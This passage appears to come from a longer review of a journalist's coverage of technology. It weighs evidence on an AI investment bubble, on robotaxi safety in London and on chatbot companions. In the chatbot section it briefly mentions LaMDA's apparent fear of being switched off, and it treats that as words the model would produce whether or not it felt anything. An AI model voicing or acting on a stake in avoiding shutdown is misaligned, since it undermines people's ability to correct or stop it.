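The IMF's own chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, disagreed with the emphasis on debt. He said that month that a crash would hurt shareholders but was less likely to spread through the financial system, because companies weren't paying for the boom with borrowed money. This was mostly true of giants such as Microsoft and Google, which had large profits to spend, but less true of smaller firms. *AI's double bubble trouble* names Cipher Mining and Terawulf, which were expanding largely through debt, including convertible notes, which are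 loans the lender can swap for shares. Some big companies had also begun to borrow heavily. Oracle, which was building data centres for OpenAI, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025.

AI shares are hard to value partly because some investors are betting on AGI. The Conversation's *What could burst the AI bubble* cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that technology able to raise living standards for everyone on Earth would be worth $14 quadrillion. On that figure, even a one in a thousand chance of success would be worth $14 trillion. But Russell was estimating the value to humanity, and the companies' shareholders would collect only a fraction of it. Share prices based on such a distant prospect can also fall without much news. In March 2000, an American article warning that internet companies were running out of cash made many people rethink their investments.

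The word "meagre" is harder to defend in late 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). But it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

A company can sustain losses like that if its revenue keeps growing fast, but OpenAI's revenue may have stopped doing that. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months don't prove much, but someone who expected the bubble to burst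 would look for a slowdown like this.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from about 800 million a year earlier. The annualised revenue, including everything businesses pay, works out to only about $42 per user. Business customers may be getting little in return. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than in the previous year's survey. The other 63% could cut their AI spending in a recession with little effect on their profits.

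The headline gave no date for the burst, so it is hard to say the forecast has failed. As late as November 2026, Anthropic was amending the paperwork it needed to sell shares to the public, which companies rarely do during a crash. At least for OpenAI, the financial case for a bubble looks weaker than in October 2025 on revenue and about as strong on losses. OpenAI's accounts aren't enough to judge the whole industry, since Google and Microsoft can pay for AI out of other businesses.

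Nobody can test the other forecast, that AI will survive a burst, until one happens, but it seems very likely to be right. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the internet bubble, but people kept using Amazon and the internet. Running an existing model costs far less than developing the next one, and anyone can download capable models and run them on their own hardware. The forecast claims little, though, because a crash could bankrupt many AI companies and slow research for years without being "the end of AI".

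In August 2025, two months before the article, Sparkes had raised a more difficult question on social media, asking what all the data centres would be for after the bubble. The internet boom left fibre-optic cable that telephone and internet companies could use cheaply for decades. AI chips age much faster. Owners typically write them off over five or six years, and newer chips do so much more work per unit of electricity that an old one may not be worth running. The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections last longer.

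Scientists could use some of the chips for weather forecasting or simulations, which need the same kind of arithmetic, but probably not nearly enough to fill the data centres. Most plausibly, a new owner would buy a bankrupt company's AI data centre cheaply and use it to sell AI at a lower price. If so, a crash would make AI cheaper to use for a while but new models harder to fund.

### Driverless taxis in London

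Sparkes's comment piece on robotaxis appeared while companies were preparing for trials in London. Two months earlier, the government had said it would allow small services without a safety driver from spring 2026, sooner than planned. Human drivers had hit Sparkes while he was cycling, and he compared machines' mistakes with people's.

This is a sensible place to start because cyclists already face danger from drivers who are tired, drunk, angry or looking at a phone. Someone who judges a robotaxi against a perfect driver, rather than these drivers, will reject it after its first crash.

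Driverless cars don't have those failings, but they may misread a scene that any person would understand, and every car running the same software may make the same mistake. In December 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. A company can correct such a fault across its whole fleet with an update, which nobody can do for human drivers, but until then the fault remains in every car running that software.

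British law also compares self-driving vehicles with human drivers, but sets a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A car could be safer than the average driver and still fail to meet this standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

The most detailed crash figures come from Waymo's own researchers, who published a peer-reviewed comparison in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. They estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had in the same cities over the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The human figure is an estimate because people don't report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own.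 Adjusting for unreported crashes is unlikely to account for such large reductions by itself.

The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause fewer than one over the distance Waymo studied. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the city's mayor, announced a public hearing in *How safe are robocabs* (2026). The notes to the announcement list both Waymo's safety data and a Bloomberg article headed "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers".

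American results may not carry over to London. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, told Ball in *Robotaxis a solution in search of a problem* that pedestrians and other road users in London may not accept what Americans accept. London has zebra crossings, and people can legally cross almost anywhere, so a car that waits for every pedestrian who might step out could be very safe but hardly move.

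Stilgoe also pointed out that London has spent two decades getting cars out of its centre, and robotaxis could bring some back. For cyclists, the added traffic matters as much as how well robotaxis drive. If Waymo's 82% reduction in risk held in London, a robotaxi mile would carry 18% of the risk of a human-driven one. Cyclists would then be safer overall if more than about a fifth of robotaxi miles, including empty ones, replaced human-driven miles. They would be less safe if nearly all the passengers came from buses and the Tube.

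At Waymo's London launch event, the local transport minister, Lilian Greenwood, said she expected cars like Waymo's to make the city's roads safer, road.cc reported. She also promised government support through passenger pilots. Uber and Lyft said they were ready to start their own services when the law allowed.

In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, the charity Cycling UK accepted that robotaxis could replace many car journeys and free parking spaces for cycle lanes. But it wanted rules that would make the roads much safer than they are now, "not just safe enough", which is a stricter standard than a comparison with today's drivers. The London Assembly invited the London Cycling Campaign and a disabled people's transport group to its hearing on 24 June 2026, along with Waymo, the taxi app Freenow and Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software. London politicians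 were still asking the companies how safe their cars were, two years after the Act and ten months after Sparkes's comment.

### Relationships with chatbots

Sparkes's review "Whatever we desire" ran in New Scientist's issue of 17 January 2026. According to the standfirst, AI chatbots can take on many roles in people's lives, and Sparkes asked what kind of relationships we should form with them. The editorial in that issue was fairly hopeful about chatbots in psychiatry, provided people guarded against their flaws. The issue also had a news item about chatbots missing serious problems in women's health.

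The book, *Love Machines* (Muldoon, 2026), is by James Muldoon, a sociologist and research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute. It describes people who use AI as a friend, lover or therapist, and "deathbots", which imitate someone who has died. It came out two days before the issue date, according to the London Review Bookshop.

Muldoon interviewed people who turn to chatbots for company. One of them, Lamar, plans to adopt children with Julia, his AI girlfriend, and told Muldoon that she "will help me raise them as their mother", according to the New Statesman (2026). If the children ask why their mother is a language model, he intends to tell them that humans can't really be trusted. Muldoon interviewed too few people to establish how common such strong attachments are.

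Milder uses are common. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a third of a British sample had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so every week, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*. Replika, an app in which users design a character to confide in or flirt with, reports more than 40 million users, though that probably includes many who tried it once and left.

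To make a language model a convincing partner, the developer gives it a description of the character to play, and the app saves facts about the user and adds them to the text from which the model predicts its next words. This lets Julia ask about Lamar's day at work. Muldoon's publisher quotes one companion telling a user, "When you hurt, I hurt." As with LaMDA's apparent fear of being turned off, the model would probably write such a line whether or not it felt anything. The user's feelings are real in either case, and Muldoon's argument is mostly about what companies do with them.

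In *AI partners who can't say no*, Cooper (2026) draws attention to the imbalance of power between vulnerable users and companies that want to make money from them. A user may tell the app things that no friend knows. The company that receives those secrets also sets the price and can change the character at any time. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role play from its app without giving users a say, and many said their partners had become cold overnight.

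The incentives are also worrying. A human therapist hopes a patient will eventually stop coming, but a company that charges by the month loses money when a lonely customer finds friends and cancels. The New Statesman puts the AI girlfriend market at $2.8 billion. That is small compared with OpenAI's revenue, but general chatbot companies also need to earn more from each user, and people pay for things they feel attached to.

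Cooper also asks how men will treat women once they are used to a partner they can customise and mute. People look for AI girlfriends nearly ten times as often as AI boyfriends, according to research the New Statesman cites. This makes the question reasonable, but it doesn't show that these men go on to treat women worse.

The best argument for chatbot companions is that some people have nobody else. Muldoon grants that the most awkward or wounded people might benefit, but one critic quoted by Book Marks rejected that concession outright, calling the future he describes "a dehumanised hell". A four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people in 2025 offers some evidence for caution. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who spent the most time with a chatbot tended to be lonelier at the end. But lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the result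 doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

When Sparkes asks what kind of relationships we should have with AI, he assumes that we will have some. A third of that British sample already uses AI for support or company, so his assumption seems more realistic than the critic's wish to scrap the whole business. That level of use also makes the companies' conduct more important, because they decide what a companion remembers, what it costs and whether it ever encourages a user to call a friend.

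### Regulation and extinction risk

When Sparkes has written about rules for technology, he has usually dealt with a specific product and harm, such as age checks that expose adults' data. No catalogue entry or post names him as the author of a story about whether AI could cause human extinction. This doesn't show what he thinks of the risk, since reporters at a weekly magazine divide up subjects, and he may have covered it in a story catalogued without his name.
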